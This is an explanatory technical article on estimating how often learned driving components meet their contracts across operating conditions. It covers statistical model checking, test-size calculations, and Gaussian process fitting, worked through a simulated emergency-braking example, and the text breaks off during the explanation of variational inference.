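# Mapping how often a learned component meets its contract across operating conditions

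## Why one pass rate is not enough

A learned component is a part of a larger machine whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and a camera system that estimates a car's distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers can't tell by inspecting the trained network whether it will work at dusk or in rain, so they test it, often in simulation, where a computer generates the scene, the sensor readings and the vehicle's motion. Mapping is a form of testing that estimates how often the component does its job under each combination of conditions.

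Testing a component or a whole system requires a statement of what it must do. Engineers write this as a contract, which specifies the result it must deliver if certain assumptions about the conditions hold. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use automatic emergency braking as an example in *ScenicProver*, a tool for building safety arguments. The top-level contract requires the car to keep its distance from the car in front, and smaller contracts cover the parts. The perception system must output a distance within a given error, the control system must brake fully when that distance falls below a danger threshold, and full braking must slow the car by a given amount.

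Each simulation run plays out a randomly drawn scene and ends in a pass or a fail. Vin and colleagues define a run as satisfying the contract if the result holds whenever the assumptions hold, so a run that breaks the assumptions counts as a pass. This is standard logic, but it can inflate the pass rate. If the contract assumes a dry road and half the simulated roads are wet, half of the runs pass whatever the component does. The pass rates below include only runs in which the assumptions hold.

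Statistical model checking repeats such runs to estimate a pass probability or to decide whether it exceeds a required value. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys the approach. Each run yields a 1 or a 0, so ordinary statistical methods apply. The method requires only the ability to execute the system, which makes it suitable for a neural network that is hard to analyze in other ways. However, the answer holds only with a chosen confidence, and an accurate answer requires a very large number of runs. Testers also easily overlook that whatever varies from run to run must follow a probability distribution. For example, the pass probability is undefined if nobody has specified how often it rains in the simulated world.

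### The weak spot in the average

Suppose a car's camera has to detect a stationary vehicle in time for the car to brake. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The testers try every combination of ten speeds and ten light levels, with the same number of runs for each of the 100 combinations. In 95 of them the car always stops. In the other five, all fast approaches at dusk, it stops with probability 0.8. The average pass rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. It would be correct to report that the system passes 99% of the time, but a driver in one of the five bad combinations faces a one-in-five chance of failure, twenty times the average failure rate.

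The 0.99 also depends on the mix of conditions. On a winter commute where half of all approaches fall into the weak five, the same car would average 0.90. Its failure rate would be ten times higher, even though the component had not changed.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured the recall for people, or the share of people found, of an object detector trained on a large set of driving images. Recall was 0.653 over all 24,650 people in the test images. It was 0.650 in clear daytime scenes, 0.581 on rainy nights, and 0.250 in fog at dawn or dusk. The pooled figure is therefore close to the recall on clear days but far above the recall in fog.

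The fog estimate is based on only 22 people, of whom the detector found five. (The raw share is 0.23, and a statistical prior raises the estimate to 0.25.) If the 22 were independent cases, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.45, which is very wide but still well below the clear-day recall. Several of them may have been in the same image, in which case the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The detector seems to do worse in fog, but we know very little about how much worse, and the pooled rate does not show the weakness or the uncertainty about its size.

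### From a number to a function

The remedy is to stop asking for one number. Write x for the operating parameters, the measurable conditions that form the axes of the map, such as speed and light level. Everything else that differs between runs at the same x (the colour of the obstacle, say, or its exact position in the lane) is averaged-out variation, which the simulator draws afresh each time from a stated distribution. The satisfaction function is then

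f(x) = P(contract met | operating parameters = x).

The value of f at a given x is the satisfaction probability there. Someone, usually a safety engineer or a regulator, also has to set a threshold p*, the lowest acceptable satisfaction probability. The acceptable conditions form the set {x : f(x) ≥ p*}, and the boundary consists of the conditions where f(x) = p*. With p* = 0.99, the braking example has 95 combinations inside the set and five outside. The map is an estimate of f over all operating parameters, together with its uncertainty.

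Anyone who knows how often each condition occurs can compute the average pass rate from f by weighting its values accordingly. But they can't recover f from the average, because infinitely many functions have an average of 0.99.

The step from a single pass rate to a function of operating conditions can be traced fairly clearly to Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014). In *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, they describe their contribution as moving model checking from estimating a number to estimating a function. They studied random models of epidemics and gene expression, where x held uncertain rates, such as how fast an infection spreads. The same definition applies when x holds speed and lighting. Their main theorem is harder to transfer, because it shows that f is smooth under mild conditions for that class of models, which does not include a driving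 simulator containing a neural network.

### What a separate test in every cell would cost

The obvious way to estimate f is to divide the conditions into cells and test each one on its own. The cheapest test of this kind accepts a cell only if every run passes. If the true satisfaction probability in the cell were below p*, the chance of n passes in a row would be below p* multiplied by itself n times. Choose n so that this chance is at most δ, and an unbroken series of passes supports the claim "at least p*" with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

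n = ln(δ) / ln(p*),

rounded up. For p* = 0.95 and 95% confidence the formula gives 58.4, so 59 runs. For p* = 0.99 it gives 299.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to set the size of tests for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, but only as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes that every trial is equally likely to fail. The test set holds a fixed number of faces for each year of age from 12 to 17, and a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. Runs at a single x meet the assumption if the tester draws the remaining variation afresh for each run. If the tester instead spreads the runs at random across a cell, the claim covers the average over the cell. That average can hide a small region where the component fails more often, just as the overall average hid the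 five bad combinations.

Making many claims also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. At 95% confidence, each test has up to a 5% chance of accepting a cell that lies below the threshold, so if all 100 cells lay just below it, about five would pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the claims. Each of the 100 tests then uses δ = 0.0005, and the claims hold jointly with 95% confidence.

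| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs per cell | Runs for a 10 by 10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.95, each cell taken alone | 59 | 5,900 |
| At least 0.95, all 100 cells together | 149 | 14,900 |
| At least 0.99, each cell taken alone | 299 | 29,900 |
| At least 0.99, all 100 cells together | 757 | 75,700 |

These are best cases, because they allow no failures. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) tabulates the effect of a single failure. At 95% confidence, 60 runs with no failures support a reliability of 95.1%, while 60 runs with one failure support 92.3%, and it takes about 100 runs with one failure to get back above 95%. Even a component whose true pass rate is 99.9% in every cell will show at least one failure in about 26 of the 100 cells when each gets 299 runs.

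A simpler formula that works for any number of failures requires even more runs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of camera-guided landing, bounds the gap between the observed and true rates by √(−ln δ / 2n). Lowering that bound to one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 14,979 runs for each cell.

Adding a third operating parameter with ten levels, such as rain, raises the number of runs from 29,900 to 299,000. At one minute per run, that takes about 208 days on one machine. In *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2022) consider this approach computationally unfeasible because the statistical analysis must start from scratch at each parameter value.

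### Where the savings come from

If the car stopped in 299 out of 299 approaches at 50 km/h in good light, it will very probably do well at 55 km/h in the same light. Testing each condition separately ignores that evidence. A method that also counts each run as evidence about nearby conditions needs fewer runs per condition, though how many fewer depends on the problem. In the simplest experiment of their 2014 paper, Bortolussi and colleagues estimated a function that falls smoothly along a single axis. They made five runs at each of 46 parameter values and pooled them in this way. Separate tests would have needed about 20 runs per value, on average, to be as accurate.

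Choosing where to test also reduces the number of runs needed. For example, in a slow approach in bright light, the car has passed all 30 runs, and the surrounding conditions look perfect too. Another 269 runs there would almost certainly leave the verdict unchanged. The 30 passes alone support a pass rate of only about 0.905, but the results from neighbouring conditions make it reasonable to stop early. Stopping early also makes sense where the car has failed ten runs out of twenty, because that condition will not turn out to have a pass rate of 0.99. The verdict is open only near the boundary, and settling it there takes many runs because, as Legay and Delahaye point out, a test needs more runs to draw a finer distinction around the threshold.

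In statistics, level-set estimation is the task of finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold, using few evaluations. Before the method was applied to learned components, Bryan et al. (2005), in *Active Learning for Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, chose their evaluations to locate such a boundary and cut the computation for a cosmology problem by an order of magnitude. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested learned controllers for a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant under disturbances such as sensor noise and delay. They argue that grid and random testing use too many runs far from the boundary, and report that their own acquisition rule, the formula that scores candidate conditions and picks the next run, needed 152 runs where alternatives needed 280 to 320. Each run returned a graded score, which carries more information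 than a pass or fail, so these run counts do not transfer to pass/fail testing.

Both savings require a model that can spread the evidence from a few runs over all conditions and track where evidence is still missing. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any run, it describes a range of curves or surfaces that f might follow, and each result makes some of these more plausible and others less so. The updated distribution gives a mean and a variance at every point, including points that nobody has simulated. The mean is the best estimate of f, and the variance is small near the runs and large far from them. The process is called Gaussian because it assumes that the function's values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution is unbounded, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so in practice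 the process describes a transformed version of f.

How far the evidence spreads depends on the kernel, the function that sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. In the common kernels, the correlation is close to one for neighbouring points and fades with distance, at a rate set by a number called the length scale. If the length scale for speed is long, a run at 50 km/h provides a good deal of evidence about performance at 80 km/h; if it is short, the run provides little evidence about 60 km/h. The choice of kernel and length scale is an assumption about the component, and it can be wrong. If the detector fails abruptly once the street lamps switch on, a process whose kernel is suited to gradual change will use the good results from before the switch to predict good results just after it, and will assign high confidence to that wrong prediction.

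The conditions themselves also need limits. For automated vehicles, the operational design domain sets these limits by declaring the conditions in which a system is designed to function. Following the standard ISO 34503, the guide *Operational Design Domain* lists what such a declaration can include: geography, road type, speed, weather and light, traffic, infrastructure and the state of the vehicle, including whether its sensors are clean. It recommends testable attributes, which rules out "normal weather". All the required conditions must hold at the same time, since a system approved for use at night may not be approved for heavy rain. In the braking example, a single speed limit low enough for dusk would be needlessly low at noon. A map over speed and light together shows how the acceptable speed falls as the light fades. An engineer needs this information to draw a permitted region,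 the part of the mapped conditions in which the component may be used.

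## Deciding what to map

Before the first run, testers decide which conditions to vary, what to leave to chance, what counts as success and how often the component must succeed. Two teams that make these choices differently could produce different maps for the same camera and brakes, even if they test with equal care.

### Which conditions become axes

A condition is worth including as an axis of the map if it changes how often the component meets its contract and the simulator can set it. If the map will be used to limit when the component operates, the vehicle must also be able to measure the condition on the road, just as it must measure its speed to follow a rule such as "not above 50 km/h".

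Speed is clearly a condition worth mapping. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the American motoring association AAA drove cars towards a stationary dummy vehicle on a closed course. Models from 2017 and 2018 avoided a collision in 73% of runs at 12 mph, 47% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The 2024 models avoided every collision up to 35 mph. AAA then tested four cars that had avoided collisions at the lower speeds. Three of them avoided the target at 45 mph, but none of those three did at 55 mph. The percentages are rough because so few cars were tested, but performance clearly declines with speed, and in the newer cars the decline starts at a higher speed. In an earlier round of AAA tests in simulated rain, cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, according to SlashGear's *AAA study finds vehicle safety systems are negatively impacted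 by rain*.

Testers will not think of every relevant condition unaided, so a checklist helps. ISO (2023), the international standards body, sorts operating conditions into three classes in its standard ISO 34503. Scenery elements are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. For a camera-based braking system, the checklist might lead to these choices:

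| Condition | Class in ISO 34503 | Can the car measure it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Dynamic elements | Yes | Axis |
| Light level | Environmental conditions | Yes, with a light sensor | Axis |
| Wet road surface | Scenery elements | Only roughly | Axis or averaged out |
| Colour of the stopped vehicle | Dynamic elements | Not before detecting it | Averaged out |
| Wind | Environmental conditions | Rarely | Left out |

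The map leaves out wind, following *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), which includes conditions that affect visibility or the vehicle's dynamics, such as fog and ice, but neglects wind and temperature. That seems reasonable for a braking car, but a map for a small drone would need to include wind.

The checklist doesn't show which conditions matter for a particular failure. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) identify these conditions by starting from the failure. Their example is a self-parking car that fails to detect an object adequately. They list the events that lead to this hazard and follow from it, then ask which conditions influence each event. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, road curvature and the car's speed. Braking depends on the road surface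 and speed.

They also give the conditions units. An axis can show visibility in metres, rainfall in centimetres per hour or light in lux, but not just "fog". Their scheme then divides these scales into named bands, such as medium speed for 31 to 60 km/h. A map should keep the original number, since the boundary may well fall in the middle of a band.

The simulator also has to reproduce how each condition affects the vehicle. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) traces the effect of weather on a vehicle's motion to the friction between tyre and road, so the vehicle model has to include that friction. If a simulator adds rain to the camera image but leaves tyre grip unchanged, the map's rain axis will show only the effect on detection and will overstate how often the component meets its contract.

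### How far the axes extend

Each axis needs a lower and an upper limit. *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that all possible conditions lie in a bounded set known to the testers in advance. Its example is an aircraft's weight, which lies between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight. Road conditions seldom have such natural limits, so the range has to come from the intended use. ISO calls the conditions that a system will meet in service its target operational domain, and notes that this domain often extends beyond the operational design domain.

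A good range covers the target domain and, where possible, some conditions in which the component fails. If the component performs acceptably everywhere on the map, the testers still don't know where it starts to fail. Regulation can also set the range. As AAA described it in 2024, a US rule due in 2029 will require new cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h). A map whose speed axis ends at 80 km/h could not support a claim of compliance.

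Setting the range of each axis separately can produce combinations of conditions that never occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parameter ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. For a car, a high sun in a clear sky doesn't occur with five lux of light. Testers should remove such combinations before testing, because runs on them provide no evidence about real driving.

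A condition that the vehicle can't measure may still be useful as an axis. Quindlen and colleagues allow for parameters that nobody knows during operation, and a vehicle's mass may be one of them. The map then shows how much mass matters, but nobody can enforce a limit on an unknown mass. Either the permitted region has to be safe for every mass in the range, or the testers have to average over mass.

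### What to leave to chance

Write w for the averaged-out variation and p(w) for its probability distribution. The satisfaction probability is then

f(x) = ∫ 1[contract met at (x, w)] p(w) dw,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the run meets the contract and 0 if it doesn't. The integral adds up the probability of all the variation under which the component succeeds. Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, study the same quantity for manufactured products. During development, they point out, engineers can set both x and w, but once the product is in use w varies outside anyone's control.

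In *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification*, Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez (2025) define the acceptable set as every x at which the probability of failure is at most α, so α = 0.05 corresponds to p* = 0.95. They assume the distribution of w is known. For a car on public roads it often isn't, and the resulting set can depend heavily on it.

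Suppose that at a certain speed a car stops in time with probability 0.99 on a dry road and 0.80 on a wet one. (These numbers are invented.) If wetness is part of the averaged-out variation and 5% of the simulated roads are wet, the satisfaction probability is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.98.

If 30% of the roads are wet, it is

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 0.93.

With a threshold of 0.95, this speed is acceptable for a car in a dry town but not for the same car in a rainy one. It becomes unacceptable when the wet share passes about 21%.

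The distribution should therefore come from records of the place where the vehicle will drive, and testers should publish it with the map. It may also have to change along the axes. If light level is an axis and dim light mostly means winter afternoons, roads will be wet more often at the dark end than at the bright end. Using one annual figure for how often roads are wet would then make performance in dim light look too good.

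Inatsu and colleagues propose a cautious method for when the distribution is unknown. They choose a reference distribution, consider every distribution within a set distance of it, and take the lowest satisfaction probability among them. In the example, the reference could be a 5% wet share, with shares of up to 30% allowed. The lowest satisfaction probability would then be 0.93, and the testers would reject the speed. If the true share is close to 5%, they will have rejected a speed at which the car meets the threshold.

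It also helps to record whether the road was wet in each run. Testers can then recombine the dry and wet results for a different share of wet runs without simulating anything new. But this takes enough wet runs, and at a 5% share, 400 runs contain only about 20.

Wetness should be an axis when it changes the result substantially, when the share of wet conditions is uncertain or differs between places, and when the car can detect it. The map then shows 0.99 for dry roads and 0.80 for wet ones, and the engineers can permit the system on dry roads and switch it off on wet ones. If the car can't detect a wet road, the engineers can't write that rule and must either assume a pessimistic wet share or require the wet-road figure to reach the threshold on its own.

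Another option is to add "the road is dry" to the contract's assumptions, so that the map doesn't cover wet roads. This can be a sensible way to begin, because every extra axis makes the map more work to build.

### Testing the component or the whole vehicle

A contract can cover the learned component alone or the complete vehicle. A component contract might require the estimated distance to the car ahead to be accurate to within one metre. A contract for the complete vehicle might require it to stop in time. This second kind is called closed-loop because the component's output steers or brakes the vehicle, and the vehicle's motion determines the next camera image.

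The self-parking car of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance has a closed-loop safety requirement that it must not collide with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still. Meeting this requirement depends on the object detector, the path planner, the path follower, and the emergency brake, so testing the detector alone can't show whether the car meets it.

Testers can run component tests on individual images, recorded or simulated, without modelling the brakes. A bad result points directly to the component, and a good result remains valid if the manufacturer later changes the brakes. But a good result doesn't establish that the car will stop, because the timing of errors matters as well as their number. At 70 km/h a car covers about 19 metres per second. Say its camera takes ten images per second and the detector has a 90% success rate, missing ten images out of a hundred. If those misses are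 scattered, each one delays detection by a tenth of a second, or about two metres. If all ten come in a row as the car nears the obstacle, they delay detection by a second, or about 19 metres.

A closed-loop test includes such effects because it measures the outcome. Its result applies only to the combination of parts in the simulation, so retuning the controller requires new runs. It is also less useful for finding the cause of a failure. AAA's track tests, for example, measured whole cars, so the fall in success between 12 and 35 mph could have come from late detection, longer braking distances or both.

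Component results can support a claim about the vehicle if the other parts have contracts too. In the braking example of Vin and colleagues, the contracts for perception, control and braking together imply the contract for the whole car. If each component fails its contract in at most 1% of runs under given conditions, then at least one fails in at most 3% of runs, and the car keeps its distance in at least 97%. This holds even if the failures tend to occur together. But each contract has to cover the car's whole approach, since a 1% failure rate per image could mean a failure in nearly every run.

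The choice of contract also affects which operating conditions to use as the map's axes. Tyre grip does not affect a distance estimate made from a single image, but it can determine whether the car stops.

### Recording a pass or a margin

The simplest record of a run is a pass or a fail. Many simulations can also provide a margin, the amount by which the run met or missed the contract. Quindlen and colleagues use a single number for each run, positive when the system meets the requirement and zero or negative when it doesn't. For requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals change over time, they can calculate this number directly from the requirement.

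One method uses margins instead of pass/fail results because pass/fail results require several runs at every condition, which leaves fewer runs for other conditions. With margins, one run per condition can be enough, but the method assumes that the margins at each condition follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. The choice between margins and pass/fail results therefore affects how testers can fit the map.

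A useful margin varies on both sides of zero. The distance left at standstill does this if the simulator lets the car drive through the obstacle and counts the overshoot as negative. Impact speed is less useful because it is zero for every successful stop, whether the car had ten metres to spare or ten centimetres. Some contracts have no natural margin, such as one that requires a system to read a road sign correctly. Pass/fail results are enough in those cases, and Quindlen and colleagues note that they work for every type of system. Where a margin exists, testers should keep it, because they can convert it to a pass or a fail later but can't recover it from a pass/fail result.

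### Setting the threshold

The threshold p* should follow from the consequences of failure and how often the situation arises. If a car needs its emergency braking once in 50,000 km and the braking fails one time in twenty, there will be one collision per million kilometres on average. A regulator can compare this figure with the record of drivers who don't have the system, which is easier than judging 0.95 on its own. A stricter threshold also requires more runs, as the separate tests of each cell showed.

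Using one threshold for the whole map is a simplification. A car that hits an obstacle at 70 km/h has more than five times the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h, so there is a case for demanding a higher satisfaction probability at higher speeds. Testers should set any threshold before they see results, or they will be tempted to choose one the component happens to meet.

Because the map is an estimate, testers can accept a condition that is below the threshold or reject one that is above it. If they wrongly accept a condition, people ride in a vehicle that fails more often than anyone agreed to. Rejecting a condition that should have passed makes the system less useful, and people can also die if the driver then has to brake without help.

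These costs determine how sure the testers should be before they accept a condition. Let q be the probability, given the runs so far, that f(x) ≥ p*. Let A be the cost of wrong acceptance and R the cost of wrong rejection. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of qR. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

q ≥ A / (A + R).

If wrong acceptance is 99 times as bad as wrong rejection, the testers should accept only when q is at least 0.99. This threshold is separate from p*, which concerns how often the component succeeds, because q measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that it succeeds often enough.

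Published methods treat the two errors differently. One estimator from Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech and colleagues accepts a condition when q exceeds one half, which amounts to treating both errors as equally bad. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) lets the user set the required probability. Christensen and colleagues, who derive an operational design domain from recorded data, set a "false-exclusion budget" for good conditions left outside the domain but allow no condition already known to be bad inside it.

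### The braking example

A simplified version of the braking example, with invented numbers, shows how these choices work together. A car with camera-based braking approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane, and the contract requires that, on a dry road in daylight, the car stops before touching it. Speed is the only axis and runs from 20 to 100 km/h. For each run, the simulator draws the stationary vehicle's type, colour and exact position, and the camera noise, from stated distributions. The margin is the distance left, in metres, when the car stops, with any overshoot counted as negative. The threshold p* is 0.95.

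The testers have made two runs. At 30 km/h the car stopped with 3 metres to spare, a margin of +3 m. At 70 km/h it overshot by 2 metres, a margin of −2 m. One good stop at 30 km/h doesn't establish that the car would stop in time in 95% of such approaches, and the testers have no results for speeds between 30 and 70 km/h.

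## Fitting the map from a limited number of runs

The testers can use the two runs at 30 and 70 km/h to estimate the braking car's satisfaction probability at every speed from 20 to 100 km/h. The map will be poor, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with so few runs. Margins come first because their calculation has an exact answer, while pass/fail results need an approximation.

### From margins to a satisfaction probability

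Quindlen and colleagues start from the mean margin ȳ(x), the average distance the car would have left over very many runs at speed x. Nobody observes it directly. A single run gives ȳ(x) plus noise, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, the same at every speed. The run meets the contract if its margin is positive, so

f(x) = Φ(ȳ(x) / ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

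The mean margin gets a Gaussian process prior, which states what the testers assume before any run. Its kernel is usually the squared exponential, which *Weighted Euclidean Distance Matrices over Mixed Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (2025) writes as

k(x, x′) = v exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

with v for the prior variance and ℓ for the length scale. Some papers leave out the 2, so a length scale of 20 km/h in this formula corresponds to about 28 km/h in theirs.

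Let **y** be the list of measured margins, K the matrix of kernel values between every pair of runs, **k** the list of kernel values between a new speed x and each run, and I the identity matrix. After the runs, the mean margin at x has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ:

μ = **k**ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ **y**

Σ = v − **k**ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ **k**

The estimated satisfaction probability averages f over that distribution, which gives

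p = Φ(μ / √(Σ + ε²)).

Of the two variances under the root, Σ measures uncertainty about the mean margin and shrinks as testers make more runs nearby. The other, ε², measures real variation between runs, which more runs do not reduce.

For the braking car, we use a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 4 m², a length scale of 20 km/h and a noise variance of 1 m². The two runs have margins of +3 m at 30 km/h and −2 m at 70 km/h. The kernel value between them is 4 × exp(−1600/800) = 0.54, so K + ε²I has 5 on the diagonal and 0.54 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the margins gives weights of 0.651 for the 30 km/h run and −0.470 for the 70 km/h run.

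At 40 km/h, the kernel values are 3.53 with the nearer run and 1.30 with the farther one. The mean is therefore 3.53 × 0.651 − 1.30 × 0.470 = 1.69 m. The variance formula gives 1.34, and p = Φ(1.69 / √2.34) = 0.87. The same steps produce the rest of the map:

| Speed (km/h) | μ (m) | Σ (m²) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.22 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.35 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 1.69 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
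| 50 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.60 |
| 60 | −0.82 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| 70 | −1.53 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 100 | −0.61 | 3.66 | 0.39 |

At 30 km/h the car stopped 3 metres short, but the estimated mean is only 2.35 metres, because there is only one noisy run and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The estimated probability of meeting the contract, p, is 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.95, but it is an average over all the plausible values of f(30). The probability that the true pass rate at 30 km/h reaches 0.95 is only about 0.78.

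Both ends of the table look wrong. The car seems to do slightly worse at 20 km/h than at 30, and three times better at 100 km/h than at 70. Neither result comes from a run; both arise because, far from the data, the mean drifts back towards the prior mean of zero, which corresponds to the car stopping in time in half of its runs. Braking physics suggests a better prior, with a mean that falls as speed rises. The Gaussian process then models only the departure from that curve, and far from the data the map returns to the curve.

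### Choosing the kernel and its length scale

The length scale of 20 km/h was an assumption too. Changing it, with everything else the same, gives these satisfaction probabilities:

| Length scale | p at 30 km/h | p at 40 km/h | p at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 20 km/h | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 40 km/h | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The longest length scale, 40 km/h, moves the estimate at 30 km/h below the threshold, because the failure at 70 km/h now lowers estimates at speeds 40 km/h away. So with two runs, the choice of length scale determines whether the estimate at 30 km/h reaches the threshold.

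Quindlen and colleagues estimate the length scale from the runs by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the measured margins most probable. They can estimate ε in the same calculation, or separately by repeating runs at the same condition. This works with a few dozen runs or more, but two are not enough. The two braking margins are only 1.15 times as probable under a length scale of 10 km/h as under 20 km/h, and 2.8 times as probable as under 40 km/h. Because one margin is positive and the other negative, the likelihood is highest at the shortest length scale allowed, which would leave the map with no information about the speeds between the two tested. Early in a campaign it is safer to fix a plausible length scale from physical knowledge, or to try several and see whether the verdict changes.

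A map with several axes needs a separate length scale for each, since 20 km/h and 20 lux are not comparable distances. Quindlen and colleagues fit these scales using a version of the squared exponential kernel known as automatic relevance determination. If the fitted scale for an axis is very long, that axis hardly affects the margin within the range tested and is a candidate for removal.

The squared exponential also assumes that the function is extremely smooth. The Matérn kernels, a common alternative, allow rougher functions and give less certain estimates from the same runs, so they seem a sensible default for a component whose behaviour nobody has mapped. An axis of categories rather than numbers, such as the type of the stopped vehicle, needs a kernel that defines how similar a van is to a lorry. Every kernel mentioned here assumes that the function varies at the same rate everywhere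 along an axis, so none of them models a sudden jump well.

### When the noise is not normal

Quindlen and colleagues say they assume normal noise with a constant ε to keep the method simple, and leave other cases to later work. Both parts of the assumption are doubtful in a braking test.

Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so its variation between runs probably grows too. Suppose the mean margin at some speed is 2 m. With ε = 1 m the car stops in time in 98% of runs, and with ε = 2 m in only 84%. A single ε fitted to all speeds will be too large for slow approaches and too small for fast ones, so the map will overstate how often the car stops in time at high speeds where the mean margin is still positive. Some models treat ε as a second unknown function of x, but they need more runs because estimating a spread takes more data than estimating a mean.

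Rare, large failures are worse. Suppose the camera usually detects the obstacle at once, and the car stops 3 metres short on average, with a standard deviation of half a metre. In one approach in ten, the camera detects the obstacle late and the car overshoots by 10 metres. The true satisfaction probability is 0.90. About 35% of the time, ten runs at this speed include no late detection, and the testers see ten margins close to 3 metres. The normal formula would then put the failure rate at about one in a billion. Counting the same ten runs as passes shows only that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.74 at 95% confidence, which describes what the testers know much better.

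The published accuracy figures don't show how much this matters. In their first case study, an adaptive controller, Quindlen and colleagues built the reference values by repeating runs at each condition, fitting normal distributions to the results and averaging the variance over all conditions, so they scored the map against a reference that already had the assumed form. A tester can check more directly by repeating 20 or 30 runs at a few conditions, including one near the boundary, and plotting the margins. Two clusters, or a long tail on the negative side, mean the normal formula isn't safe to use.

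If the assumption holds and ε is known, using margins greatly reduces the number of runs needed. By a standard calculation of statistical information, one margin is as informative as about 1.6 pass/fail results where f = 0.5, 4.5 where f = 0.95 and 14 where f = 0.99. The reduction is largest at the high satisfaction probabilities that safety requires, but there the formula also depends most on the shape of the distribution's tail, which few runs reach.

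### Fitting passes and fails

Pass/fail results need no assumption about the shape of the noise. Runs at the same x are independent draws from the same distribution, so the number of passes s in m runs follows a binomial distribution exactly:

P(s passes | f(x)) = C(m, s) f(x)ˢ (1 − f(x))ᵐ⁻ˢ,

where C(m, s) counts the orders in which the passes can occur. With m = 1 this is the Bernoulli distribution.

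To keep f between 0 and 1, the method introduces a latent function g, which can take any real value, and sets

f(x) = σ(g(x)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The Gaussian process is then the prior for g. One common σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which *Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* (2026) applies to yes/no outcomes in clinical trials. The other is Φ, the probit choice. Under both, g = 0 means f = 0.5. A satisfaction probability of 0.95 corresponds to g = 2.94 with the logistic function and 1.64 with the probit, so a prior variance that suits one doesn't suit the other. With the probit, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, every satisfaction probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at each x before the runs.

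Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results, but the posterior here has no standard form. With normal noise, the prior and the likelihood would both be bell-shaped in the unknown values, and their product would be another normal distribution. A pass instead contributes the S-shaped factor σ(g), which is near 0 for very negative g but almost the same at g = 3 as at g = 30. This makes the posterior lopsided, and normalising it takes an integral with as many dimensions as there are tested conditions. Software therefore approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, usually found in one of three ways.

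The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. It is fast, but it does not capture the posterior's lopsidedness.

Expectation propagation approximates each tested condition's likelihood factor with a bell-shaped curve, then improves these approximations one at a time. It replaces one approximation with the exact factor and computes the mean and variance of the result. It then replaces the exact factor with a new approximation that gives the same mean and variance. The algorithm cycles through all the conditions until the approximations stop changing.

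Variational inference turns the problem into an optimization. It starts with an adjustable normal distribution q and changes its mean and covariance to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains the same intractable integral. But minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing another quantity, the evidence lower bound:

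E_q[log P(results | g)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is large when q explains the results well, and the second subtracts the distance that q has moved from the prior.

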